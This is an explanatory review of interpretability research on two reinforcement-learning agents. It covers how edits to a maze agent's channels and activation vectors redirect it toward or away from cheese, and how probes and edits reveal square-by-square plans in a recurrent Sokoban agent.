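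Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has further cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. That is plausible given how they chose the channels, but the gap could also arise because a single raised value per channel only roughly imitates the pattern that real cheese produces. Copying the complete natural pattern into the eleven channels and scoring the agent in the same way would help separate the two explanations.

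All the edits worked best for targets on or near the route from the start to the top right corner. When the researchers edited the seven most effective channels, the average score was about 0.9 for squares on that route and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from it. The edits raised the score at every distance, but often not by enough to matter. When the target was far from the route, the agent usually still went to its old destination in the upper right, and in some mazes its most probable path didn't change. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, one researcher guessed that the edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left corner and 14% for the bottom right.

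The behavioural statistics showed that real cheese in a remote place often fails to attract the agent too, so these failures are weak evidence against the channels encoding the cheese's location. But they do limit what the experiment shows about retargeting. By the test set out at the start, the network passes for targets near its habitual route and mostly fails for others.

### Subtracting the cheese

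The researchers' other method changes all 32,768 activations at once. They ran the network twice on the same maze, with the agent on its starting square, once with the cheese and once without. The difference between the two sets of activations is the cheese vector. If A(m, c, p) stands for the activations in maze m with the cheese at c and the agent at p, the vector is

V = A(m, c, start) − A(m, no cheese, start)

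As the agent moves through the maze, the researchers replace its activations with

A′(m, c, p) = A(m, c, p) + αV

where α = −1 subtracts the vector and α = +1 adds it. In 100 mazes, subtracting it greatly reduced the probability of a move towards the cheese at the decision square. The agent mostly ignored the cheese and went to the upper right. Random numbers of similar size had a different effect, making the agent's movements somewhat incoherent.

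At first sight this looks like a trick of arithmetic, since taking away the difference that the cheese makes should leave the activations of a maze without cheese. On the starting square, that is exactly what happens:

A(m, c, start) − V = A(m, no cheese, start)

But the researchers computed V only once, with the agent on the starting square, and subtracted it wherever the agent went. When the agent is on another square, the subtraction reproduces the activations of a cheese-free maze only if the cheese changes the activations exactly as it does when the agent is on the starting square.

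Turner, who supervised the project, illustrates the calculation with a layer of two activations. If they are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector is (1, 1). If the activations at a later square are (4, 3), subtracting the vector gives (3, 2). If the network would also compute (3, 2) at that square without any cheese, the edit has hidden the cheese perfectly. If it would compute (4, 1) instead, the edit has produced a combination that may never occur naturally, and the network may not behave sensibly.

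That the subtraction worked therefore suggests that the cheese has much the same effect on this layer wherever the agent stands. *Exploring shard-like behavior* provides some direct evidence for this. It kept the cheese in one corner of an empty maze, moved the agent along the diagonal, and measured how much the cheese changed the activations in each layer. The size of the change hardly depended on the agent's distance from the cheese until the last third of the convolutional layers, which comes after the layer with the eleven channels.

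The structure of the network makes this less surprising. A convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring positions, so halfway through the network, the agent's position can have had little effect on the values around distant cheese. One reader of the original post inferred that subtraction could show where the agent starts to plan its moves. Subtracting the cheese from the image's pixels would erase it, and subtraction should keep working in later layers for as long as the network is mainly decoding the picture. Planning would then start at the layer where subtraction stops working. However, subtraction could also fail for other reasons, such as the network starting to compute distances. Turner tried the subtraction at every available layer, but to choose one that looked interesting, not to find where the effect ends.

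Subtracting the vector has much the same effect on the agent as removing the cheese from the maze, but in a few mazes the two changes lead to different behavior.

Adding the cheese vector had no effect on the probability of cheese-seeking moves. Grietzer suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese in one part of the image. Subtracting it would then stop the network from detecting cheese there, while adding it would have no effect because the network has already detected the cheese. Turner found an exception in the sibling network trained with cheese in the top right 6×6 squares, where adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in the one maze he describes.

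If Grietzer's explanation is right, a cheese vector from one maze should work in another maze with the cheese in the same place, whatever the walls look like. The researchers found that it did, and that it still worked if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze, but usually not if it was further away. This fits the resampling results and means the vector is specific to cheese in one particular place.

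### A stronger pull towards the corner

Turner then looked for a second vector, to see whether the method worked for anything besides cheese. Grietzer had noticed that the agent is more strongly attracted to the top right when it can reach a square closer to the extreme corner of the image. Turner therefore took an ordinary maze m, made a copy m′ with an extra corridor leading up to that corner, and subtracted the activations:

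V = A(m′, c, start) − A(m, c, start)

(The main text of the paper prints the two terms in the opposite order and removes the cheese from m′. The order here follows the paper's appendix and Turner's own account.)

In some mazes, the unedited agent settled well below the top-right corner, but adding the top-right vector made it go all the way up. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding the whole vector had a strong one. Five or ten times the vector achieved little more, and twenty times the vector drove the agent down and to the left. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes.

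Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner, which surprised the researchers.

| Vector | When added | When subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese | no clear effect | the agent mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right | the agent goes to the extreme corner | no clear effect |

Neither Turner nor the later paper explains why the cheese vector works when subtracted but the corridor vector works when added. One simple possibility is that an edit has an effect only if it changes what the network detects in the maze. The cheese is already there, so adding its vector would change little, and there is no extra corridor for subtraction to remove. The 6×6 network doesn't quite fit this pattern, and nobody seems to have tested the explanation.

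The top-right vector also transfers between mazes, often more readily than the cheese vector does. A vector from one large maze worked well in a second, and in a third it made the agent go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. But a vector from a very small maze drew the agent to the middle of a large one. Small mazes occupy the middle of the image, with solid wall around them, so this vector may have marked a position in the image rather than strengthened a general tendency to seek the top-right corner.

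When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the extreme corner. They had expected the two edits to interfere with each other, since training had never required the network to handle either.

### How does the network find the route?

All these edits change a target location or the agent's attraction to one, and the rest of the network turns the result into moves. Mini and colleagues said in their original post that they didn't yet deeply understand how the later layers use any of the eleven channels, and their paper does not identify a circuit that turns a target location into a route.

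Such a circuit would have to take the walls into account. One standard method is a flood fill, which starts from one square and spreads along the open corridors, one square at a time, until it reaches the other. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* proposes a related method for a different network that can apply the same layers repeatedly. On this account, the network marks the dead ends and spreads the marks back along the corridors. The marks spread past a junction only once all but one of its paths are filled, until only the route between the start and the goal is left unmarked.

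The cheese-seeking network can't repeat its layers. Only seven convolutional layers follow the eleven channels, while a route between opposite corners of a 25×25 maze takes at least 48 steps. Shrinking the grid lets information travel further per layer, but not far enough to follow a long, winding corridor from the cheese back to the agent. If the network computes complete routes, it must do some of the computation before those channels or use a shortcut.

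Later work seems to have found where the calculation ends. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* compared two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other. Several channels in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to the two mazes. High values in channel 121 coincided with moving up, and high values in channel 73 with moving right.

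The study also examined decision squares in 25×25 mazes where channel 121 was strongly active. When the cheese was in its training region, the way to the cheese was up in 99.5% of these cases, and the agent's most probable move was also up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still favoured up in 95% of cases, although that was the way to the cheese in only 39%. Setting the channel to zero confirmed that it influences behaviour. This raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 52% in 15×15 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where moving up is seldom useful.

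By this layer, the network has reduced the maze to a preference for the next move. One wall can change that preference, so some earlier computation must depend on the walls, but the study doesn't identify it. The direction channels concern only the next move, so they aren't a plan.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report a possible sign of a flood fill. They grouped the positions in a layer by how similar their activations were and inspected coloured maps of the groups. In the second convolutional layer, one group seemed to extend from the agent along the path to its right and another along the path above it. They suggest that the network may be starting to spread each possible first move along the corridor it leads into, but they call the pattern fuzzy and did not test it by intervening. This early in the network, an activation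 can depend only on the part of the image within about two squares of it, so the pattern could be the first step of a flood fill or just a representation of the openings next to the agent.

*Exploring shard-like behavior* also trained probes to estimate the distance between the agent and the cheese. At the layer with the eleven channels, a probe using 10,000 activations explained 98% of the variation in distance. The next block held the information more compactly, and a single activation there gave a noticeably better estimate than one from the earlier layer. But the probes estimated straight-line distance in a maze without inner walls, so the result doesn't show how the network handles walls. The paper also cautions that its findings are correlational.

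None of these studies reports any sign of look-ahead, such as activations that represent the squares the agent will cross later or its moves after the next one. This isn't strong evidence that look-ahead is absent, because they mostly tested for other things. The network might instead have learned many rules about which opening tends to lead towards a given part of the maze. Those rules would have to be very good, since the agent found the cheese in nearly every training maze, including those of 25×25 squares.

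## Is the cheese signal a goal or only a belief about where the cheese is?

When Mini and colleagues posted their results online, they wrote that they had changed the network's goals while it ran. A reader objected in the comments that channel 55 might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese would most obviously change that belief, and channel 55 does change when the cheese moves. On this reading, raising a value elsewhere in the channel makes the agent believe the cheese is there, but its goal stays the same.

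A thermostat shows why the agent's behaviour after such an edit can't settle the question. Suppose the dial is at 20 degrees and someone tampers with the thermometer so that it reads three degrees too low. The boiler then heats the room to 23 degrees, as if someone had turned the dial to 23. The boiler responds only to the difference between the reading and the setting, so lowering one has the same effect as raising the other. We can tell them apart by checking what each normally depends on, because the reading changes with the room's temperature and the setting does not.

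By this standard, channel 55 resembles the thermometer, since its positive patch follows the cheese around the image. But an agent whose goal is the cheese might also store a destination, which would move with the cheese too. We can distinguish a belief from a destination when the agent detects the cheese but goes somewhere else. The belief should then still match the cheese's location, while the destination should be elsewhere.

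### Can a motivation be made of parts that want nothing?

Without denying that the channel encodes a location, Turner defined the cheese-seeking motivation as the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a region of the maze that tracks the cheese whenever cheese is present. Changing the agent's belief about where the cheese is would then be one way of changing the motivation. He added that any motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations that are not themselves motivational, so a channel that is part of the motivation can seem only to encode where the cheese is.

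Turner is right that motivations consist of unmotivated parts, but we can still ask what role a particular part has. In the corridor example, the second network's target was just a number, T, and no part of that network wanted anything. Yet T had a different role from the number for the agent's own square.

The definition of motivation is too broad to settle whether the cheese signal is a goal or only a belief about where the cheese is. The early layers that detect the cheese's yellow color help attract the agent to it, so they count as part of the motivation, and any edit that hid the cheese from them would count as changing the motivation. But hiding the biscuits changes whether a child goes to the cupboard, and most people would not say that it changes how much the child likes biscuits.

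The later paper's wording is similarly ambiguous. Mini and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to pinpoint internal goal representations in a trained policy network. They often use "goal" to mean the cheese itself, as when they describe channels that track the location of the goal. The channels represent the goal in that sense, but this doesn't show that they represent the aim of reaching it.

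Grietzer gave a different reason for speaking of motivation. Several channels encode the cheese's location, and each seems to start a different computation that encourages the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The best evidence is that channel 42 redirects the agent only in certain parts of the maze, whereas channel 55 works more widely. Ulisse Mini also compared the two channels with integrated gradients, which estimates how much an activation contributed to an output by adding up the output's sensitivity to that activation along a path from a baseline to its actual value. The later layers seemed to use the two channels very differently.

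This supports the idea that the network has more than one mechanism for pursuing cheese, but it places those mechanisms in the computations that the channels feed into. If a channel only gates a motivation, it is not the motivation itself. Two circuits could also use copies of the same location in different ways, so channels 42 and 55 could both be beliefs despite the difference between them.

### Would editing beliefs be enough to control an agent?

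The reader who raised the objection accepted Turner's point about reduction and agreed that changing a belief can redirect the agent, but doubted that this would give what they called scalable control. They argued that if an agent is clever enough and makes complicated plans, there is no reliable way to work out which false beliefs would produce a general kind of behaviour, such as putting all the red balls in the blue basket.

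To get this behaviour from an agent whose only goal is cheese, one would have to make it believe that moving the balls leads to cheese, and maintain that belief as the agent gathered evidence against it. If one changed the goal instead, the agent's own planning would produce the behaviour. The reader would reserve the word "values" for whatever parts of an agent allow this second kind of control. Their standard example was a utility function, which scores outcomes by how desirable they are, though they allowed that agents trained by reinforcement learning might not have one.

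Turner agreed that editing beliefs would not give scalable control, but said his main reason for doing the work was to understand how learned motivations are structured. He wanted to get a better idea of which motivations training tends to produce and how to design training accordingly.

After this exchange, much of the disagreement is about how to use the word "motivation". There is still a factual question about whether anything in the network determines what the agent seeks, separately from representing where things are.

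### The signal persists when the agent ignores the cheese

The maze agent often ignores cheese, so researchers can check what happens to the cheese signal when the agent does this. *Exploring shard-like behavior* placed cheese in different parts of an empty 15×15 maze and compared the agent's preferred moves with and without it. The cheese strongly changed the preferred moves on nearby squares and had little effect on distant ones.

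Given enough activations, probes on most layers detected the cheese perfectly even when the agent was too far away to respond to it. The study had initially hypothesized that probes on the later layers would do poorly at that distance, but even at the policy head, the final layer that produces the action probabilities, they were right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network therefore registers distant cheese while the agent moves almost as if there were none, which is what one would expect of a belief and is hard to reconcile with a goal.

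These probes tested only whether there was cheese, not where, and an empty maze is very unlike the mazes in training. But the resampling experiments support the same conclusion in ordinary mazes. When Mini and colleagues overwrote the eleven channels with values from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway. When the values came from a maze with cheese near the top right, it went to the location of that cheese. If the channels had held the agent's destination, it should have gone to the bottom right in the first case. Instead, it treated the copied location much as it treats real cheese, which it pursues in some places but not others.

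The edits fail in the same parts of the maze where real cheese fails to attract the agent. Even if the eleven channels hold a destination, some edits could have failed because cheese-seeking circuits outside those channels still responded to the real cheese. But that doesn't explain as easily why both kinds of failure occur in the same places.

The size of the edits is also weak evidence that the value in channel 55 doesn't measure how much the agent wants to be in a place. Real cheese normally produces values of about 0.6 in that channel, and the researchers used 5.5. If the value measured desire, one might expect a value nine times the natural one to attract the agent more strongly than real cheese does, but on average it attracted the agent less. The evidence is weak because the later layers may stop responding to increases above some level, and because the edit changed only one of 128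 channels.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues replaced all of channel 55 with an artificial pattern that had a high value at the target and a constant low value everywhere else. Unlike the single-value edit, this removed the real cheese's signal from the channel. The agent was just as easy to redirect, and its attraction to the real cheese fell slightly. We would expect roughly this result if the channel records where the cheese is, but we might also see it if the channel represents the agent's destination.

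### Does subtracting the cheese vector blind the agent?

A second reader, who hoped to find the layer where planning starts, was fairly sure that subtracting the cheese vector just stops the agent from seeing the cheese. Grietzer gave a similar explanation.

If the vector represented a general desire for cheese, subtracting it should make the agent less interested in cheese anywhere, and adding it should make the agent more interested. The vector depends on the cheese's location and has no effect when added, which is evidence against this interpretation.

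A more direct check compares an agent whose cheese vector has been subtracted with an unedited agent in the same maze with the cheese removed. If subtraction only hides the cheese, the two should behave identically. Mini and colleagues show that they do in two mazes but not in a third. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does, but an incomplete description.

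The third maze is weak evidence for motivation, though. Once the agent leaves its starting square, the subtraction only approximates the activations of a cheese-free maze, so some mismatches would occur even if the vector encoded only the sight of the cheese. Stronger evidence would be the edited agent avoiding the cheese, since an agent that can't see the cheese has no reason to avoid it.

The original post compares the team's results to work by Hilton and colleagues, who blinded an agent to objects in CoinRun, another Procgen game. Blinding seems the better description of the subtraction.

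A separate question is where in the network the agent goes from seeing the cheese to acting on it. *Exploring shard-like behavior* found that the agent's distance from the cheese mattered only from the last third of the convolutional layers onwards. Nearby cheese had the greatest effect in the fully connected layer that follows them, and this effect had shrunk considerably by the time the agent was about four squares away diagonally. That range roughly matches the area in which the cheese affected the agent's moves.

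These later layers are therefore a better place to look for a motivation than the eleven channels. Somewhere between the channels and these layers, the network either turns information that cheese is present into a tendency to move toward it or doesn't. But the fully connected layer also feeds the network's value estimate, so part of the effect may reflect the reward the network predicts rather than its choice of move.

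### What draws the agent to the corner?

In ordinary mazes without cheese, the agent tends to go to the upper right. Perhaps its only goal is to reach cheese, and when it sees none, it searches the corner because it expects the cheese to be where it always was in training.

This explanation does not easily account for mazes where the agent walks past the turning to cheese in plain view. The probes showed that the network can detect cheese that the agent ignores. To explain this with a single goal, one would have to suppose that the network detects the cheese but still expects to find it in the corner. It is simpler to suppose that something other than the cheese influences the agent's moves.

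That influence may not be a target either. An agent whose target was the top right corner should head there from everywhere in an empty maze. *Exploring shard-like behavior* found a clear preference for the upper right only near the other edges and corners. In the middle, the agent's moves had no distinct direction. Adding cheese in the top right corner made the agent go there much more decisively, though not from every square. The agent may need walls as cues, so this result doesn't rule out a corner target in normal mazes.

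*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggests that the network might combine the two influences by adding them. Some components would favor the move that leads to the cheese, others would favor the move that leads to the corner, and the agent would make the move with the larger total. If this is right, the agent's preference between cheese and corner may depend on the strengths of many connections. There might then be no single activation that specifies the agent's goal the way the dial specifies the thermostat's target temperature.

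The objection to channel 55 also applies to the top-right vector. Mini and colleagues made this vector by adding a corridor to the maze, so it may only represent an open corridor that isn't there. They hypothesize instead that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. Such a priority would be a motivation by the first reader's standard, because it concerns how much the agent is drawn to a place, not what the place contains. But the vector from a very small maze, which drew the agent to the middle of a large one, fits the corridor explanation better.

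### An experiment to separate belief from goal

To show that an edit changes a goal, researchers would have to make the agent seek a different kind of object without changing its record of where the cheese is. This is easiest with an agent that has learned to seek different things at different times. For example, every maze could contain cheese and a key, with the colour of the border showing which one earns the reward. A network that solves these mazes has to use the locations of both objects and the identity of the rewarded one. Researchers could look for separate activations that encode each of these three things and edit them one at a time.

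| Edit | Agent that was seeking cheese | Agent that was seeking the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the recorded location of the cheese | goes to the false location | still goes to the key |
| Switch the object sought | goes to the key | goes to the cheese |

The first edit changes a belief, so it should affect behavior only when the agent is seeking cheese. The second should redirect the agent in both cases, wherever the two objects are. After the second edit, a probe fitted to the unedited network should still decode the cheese's true location. If it doesn't, the edit may have worked by making the network represent the key as cheese.

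The same objection could apply to the second edit, which might only change the network's record of the border's colour. Researchers could guard against this by using two cues, such as a coloured border in some mazes and a symbol in others. An activation that responds in the same way when either cue means "key" is more than a record of either one. Copying it from a maze with a symbol into a maze with a border should still switch the object that the agent seeks.

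The n=5 network never had to choose between kinds of object in training, so it may have no such activation. A more modest test is possible. *Exploring shard-like behavior* proposes isolating the signal for the distance between the agent and the cheese, in the first layer where the cheese's effect depends on that distance, and patching it to see how the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent then crossed the whole maze to reach distant cheese, while probes still found the cheese in the right place, the patch would have changed the agent's pursuit of the cheese without changing where the network represents it.

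Even this would leave some doubt, because the agent might only have believed that the cheese was near. Making the agent avoid cheese that the network still locates correctly would be better evidence of a changed motivation. An agent that seeks cheese has no reason to avoid it, even if it falsely believes the cheese is near, far or missing.

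## How do we know that the Sokoban agent plans?

None of the studies of the maze agent found a plan. A maze hardly requires one, because an agent that takes a wrong turn can walk back. In the puzzle game Sokoban, one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish, so an agent benefits more from planning its moves.

### Why Sokoban punishes short-sighted moves

The agent moves around an 8×8 board with walls, four boxes and four targets, and has to get every box onto a target. When it moves into a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box is in the way, neither moves. The agent can't pull, so a box in a corner can never leave it, and a box against a wall can only slide along it.

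Bush and colleagues gave their agent a reward of +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for completing the level and −0.01 for every step. Pursuing the small rewards can make a level impossible to finish. Suppose a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a dead-end corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns 1 point at once but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the second box. To finish the level, it has to push the first box out of the way and go in. Training discounted future reward by 3% per step, so the 10 points for finishing 30 steps later are worth about 4 points now. Finishing is still worth more than the immediate point, but to choose it, the agent has to take the far end of the corridor into account before its first push.

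Sokoban on boards of arbitrary size is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

### A network that computes several times before each move

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the agent's architecture, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a network component with a memory, called the cell state, and learned gates that control how much of that memory to keep or overwrite. In a ConvLSTM, the memory consists of channels laid out like the board, and each update of a square depends mainly on the 3×3 patch around it.

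The main version, DRC(3,3), has three ConvLSTM layers and makes three passes, called ticks, through them before each move. Every layer receives the encoded board at every tick, and the top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. Each layer also receives the average and maximum of each of its own channels over the whole board, which gives it a rough summary of distant squares. After the third tick, the output layers compute the action probabilities and a value estimate.

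Each layer of the agent that Bush and colleagues studied has 32 channels of 8×8 values, or 32 memory values for every square of the board. The nine layer updates before a move let detailed information travel up to nine squares, which is enough to cross the board. The memory also carries over between moves, so this network, unlike the maze agent, can continue a computation it began several moves earlier.

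### What the agent's behaviour suggested

Guez and colleagues investigated whether a network could learn to plan without any built-in machinery for it. They looked for three kinds of behaviour that one would expect of a planner, and deliberately avoided a definition based on the network's internals. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to compute.

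DRC(3,3) did well on all three. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 96% for a large feedforward network and 84% for an architecture with built-in forward simulation. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the levels it had trained on. For a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. DRC(3,3) lost only 3.5% of its performance on boards with seven boxes, although it had trained with four.

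To test the effect of thinking time, the researchers made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing. They used medium-difficulty levels that a weaker DRC had failed in ten attempts. The extra steps raised the success rate by about 5%. An ordinary LSTM without the board-like layout showed no such gain.

These results are consistent with planning, but they could have other explanations. A large collection of good local rules might also handle new levels. The benefit of thinking time suggests planning more strongly, but the network's memory is blank when a level begins, so it might need a few steps just to process the board.

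Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) agent for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found that it sometimes takes extra time without being forced to. The agent could not stand still and lost 0.1 points for each step, ten times the usual penalty. On some levels, it still walked in a small loop and came back to the same square without touching a box, which the researchers call pacing. They recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels, and most began within the first five moves.

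Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early loops. In another test, the researchers waited until the agent was about to walk a loop, then made it stand still for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as in the original run for at least the next 30 steps. The researchers also trained new agents with a standing-still action that carried a smaller penalty than walking. These agents stood still in place of many of their loops, and the total number of steps they spent looping or standing still hardly changed.

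Most of the loops therefore seem to matter because they give the agent more time to compute. The extra time also prevented a mistake. On levels that the agent solved only when given six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

The researchers call the pacing purposeful, which may overstate the evidence. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a loop did poorly, so the network doesn't seem to represent that it is pacing. Training may have made the agent more likely to walk around while its internal state is unsettled.

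### Two predictions for every square

To find out what the network computes during this time, Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps. It solved 97.3% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. They guessed that a network with a board-like layout would plan square by square, and defined two concepts for each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, or "never" if it won't enter it again.
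- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't push one off it again.

For example, the agent might start on square 1 of a row of four squares, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 4. It finishes the level by pushing the box right twice, entering squares 2 and 3 from the left as the box leaves them to the right. Before the first push, the agent concept is therefore "left" on squares 2 and 3, the box concept is "right" there, and both are "never" everywhere else. After the first push, both concepts change to "never" on square 2.

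The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the positions in an episode only after it ended. They then trained linear probes to predict each square's label. The smallest probe used only a layer's 32 memory values for that square, and a larger one used the values for the 3×3 patch around it.

Accuracy would be a misleading measure here. On roughly nine squares in ten, the agent will never push a box again, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right about 90% of the time. Bush and colleagues used the F1 score instead. For one label, say "left", precision is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true "left" squares that it finds. The score is

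F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72. The macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five labels. A probe that always predicted "never" for boxes would get a macro F1 of about 0.19, because it would score zero on the four directions.

| Probe's input | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
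| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network memory, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Raw board, 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Network memory, 3×3 patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

The ranges cover the three layers. The single-square baseline is easy to beat because it sees only what the square holds, such as a wall, a box or a target. The comparison shows that the network has combined information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at the square it concerns. Widening the patch helped the baseline far more than it helped the probes on the network's memory, which suggests that most of the information is stored at the square itself.

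Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar box probe on their own agent, using the hard levels, which an earlier DRC(3,3) had failed to solve in ten attempts. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

If we draw the decoded labels as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes are nearly a plan in the sense of a sequence of future actions, but they don't show which box the agent will push first. Taufeeque and colleagues partly decoded this with a probe for the next box, which reached an F1 of 0.74.

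### Plans that change before the agent moves

Bush and colleagues next looked at how the arrows develop from tick to tick. Routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet, and several can grow during the same tick. This resembles bidirectional search, and later analysis of the network's weights showed how it works.

Some routes later disappear from the plan. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor, the shortest way to a target. But the box would have blocked the corridor, cutting the agent off from the square it needed to push from next and from another box it still had to move. Within six ticks, a longer route that avoided the corridor had replaced the first one. In another level, the plan for the first three ticks sent two boxes to the same target, although one of them could not reach any other target. Over the next two ticks, the plan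 changed to send the other box elsewhere.

The researchers also altered levels while the agent was playing them. When they put a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to a detour in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three examples and stayed the same in two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop revising them. If so, it repairs broken routes more reliably than it improves working ones, but ten examples on handmade levels can't establish how often either happens.

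The network produced box routes even when the researchers had removed the agent from the board. In some of these levels, the routes later vanished although nothing had moved, and nobody has explained why.

For a more systematic test, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks in each. The F1 scores of both probes rose over these ticks in all three layers, which Bush and colleagues interpret as the plan improving. The score measures how well the arrows match what the agent later does, so it would also rise if the network were settling on a bad plan. But the extra time also helps the agent solve more levels, so at least some of the change must be an improvement.

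In a further experiment, the researchers built levels with the corridor trap described above, 80 for each of four corridor lengths from 2 to 14 squares. With the shortest corridors, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra thinking steps. It needed more steps to solve half as the corridors got longer, and three when they were 14 squares long. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end. Once it reached the entrance, the plan changed from pushing the box onto the target to pushing it aside.

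This is the best behavioural evidence that the network uses extra time to look further ahead. Perceiving the board alone shouldn't take longer when the corridor is longer, since information can cross the whole board in the nine updates before a single move. The delay makes more sense if the network has to trace the corridor square by square.

Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they compared how well the probes worked with how many more medium levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. Both measures rose together, and the agent became able to improve a plan during the thinking steps at about the same time. We would expect this if the agent gains from extra time by improving its plan, but it is fairly weak evidence by itself because many abilities improve together early in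 training.

### Redirecting the agent and the boxes

To test whether the decoded routes affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. The probe's score for a label is the weighted sum w·g, where g stands for the square's 32 memory values and w for the constants that the probe has learned for that label. The researchers added the constants for the label they wanted to the memory values themselves:

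g′ = g + w

The label's score then rises by w·w, which is always positive, so the probe becomes more likely to decode that label.

They made 200 levels of each of two types by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In the first type, the agent can take a short or a long path to the area with the boxes. In the second, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by a short or a long route. Without an edit, the agent chose the short option. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level using the long option.

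In one level of the second type, the researchers added the "never" constants for box pushes to the squares along the short route, and the "right" constants to the square where the fourth box started. They made the first edit at every step and the second only until the box left that square. After four steps, the probe decoded a plan that took the box along the long route. The researchers had marked only its first push, and the network had added the rest.

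| Edited layer | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box route: trained probe | Box route: random probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes used meaningless constants of similar size. Their results for the agent's path varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points, so some of them must have diverted the agent quite often, possibly because almost any disturbance on the short path can push the agent off it, leaving only the long path.

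When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" edits and marked only the start of the long option, success fell for both the agent's path and box routes, but much more for the agent's path. The high success rates for the agent's path therefore depended heavily on closing off the alternative. The success rates for box routes are lower, but they are better evidence of whether the network follows a route that someone has written into it.

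The researchers also used edits to help the agent. They made 200 more levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent solved without thinking time. In one version, they marked the target at the corridor's mouth as a square that the agent would walk through. This edit was highly successful in layer 2, where it led the agent to solve levels it would otherwise have failed. The edit contained no instruction about the box, so the network itself must have converted a plan to walk through the square into a plan not to leave the box there.

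### Do the edits work on difficult levels?

All of these edits took place in levels designed for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar edits on the hard levels, at about 24,000 points in play. They used a more precise edit, which makes the smallest change that raises a label's score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + w × max(0, α − w·h) / (w·w)

h stands for the activations the probe reads. If the score is already above α, nothing changes. The researchers also set the scores of the other labels to zero. They counted how often the next action changed accordingly, which is an easier test than redirecting the agent for a whole level.

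| Edited route | Bush and colleagues, handmade levels | Taufeeque and colleagues, one given direction | Taufeeque and colleagues, best of three directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box | 56–81% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent | 90–99% | 7.1% | 20.7% |

Edits to box routes still worked fairly well, but edits to the agent's path mostly failed. A later study by Taufeeque and colleagues of the same network suggests that this is because information about the agent's path affects the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The levels that Bush and colleagues designed to test the agent's path begin with the agent walking without pushing a box. In ordinary play, the box routes seem to be the main plan, and the agent's path mostly follows from them.

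In the last column of the table, an edit counts as successful if the box could be sent in any of the three other directions without getting stuck in an obvious way. The researchers added this measure because edits tended to fail when they would have got a box stuck, for example by pushing it against a wall when its target was elsewhere.

### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

Two of the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set for planning now have good support. The network forms routes many moves long, and changing the routes changes what the agent does. The evidence for the third condition, that the agent evaluates plans by predicting their consequences, is mostly qualitative. It consists largely of selected examples in which the network replaces a bad route with a better one.

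The corridor edits and the resistance to bad pushes are slightly stronger evidence that the network evaluates routes, since they show that it reacts when a planned step conflicts with the rest of the board. But certain combinations of arrows, boxes and walls might suppress one another, so a bad route could fade without being evaluated.

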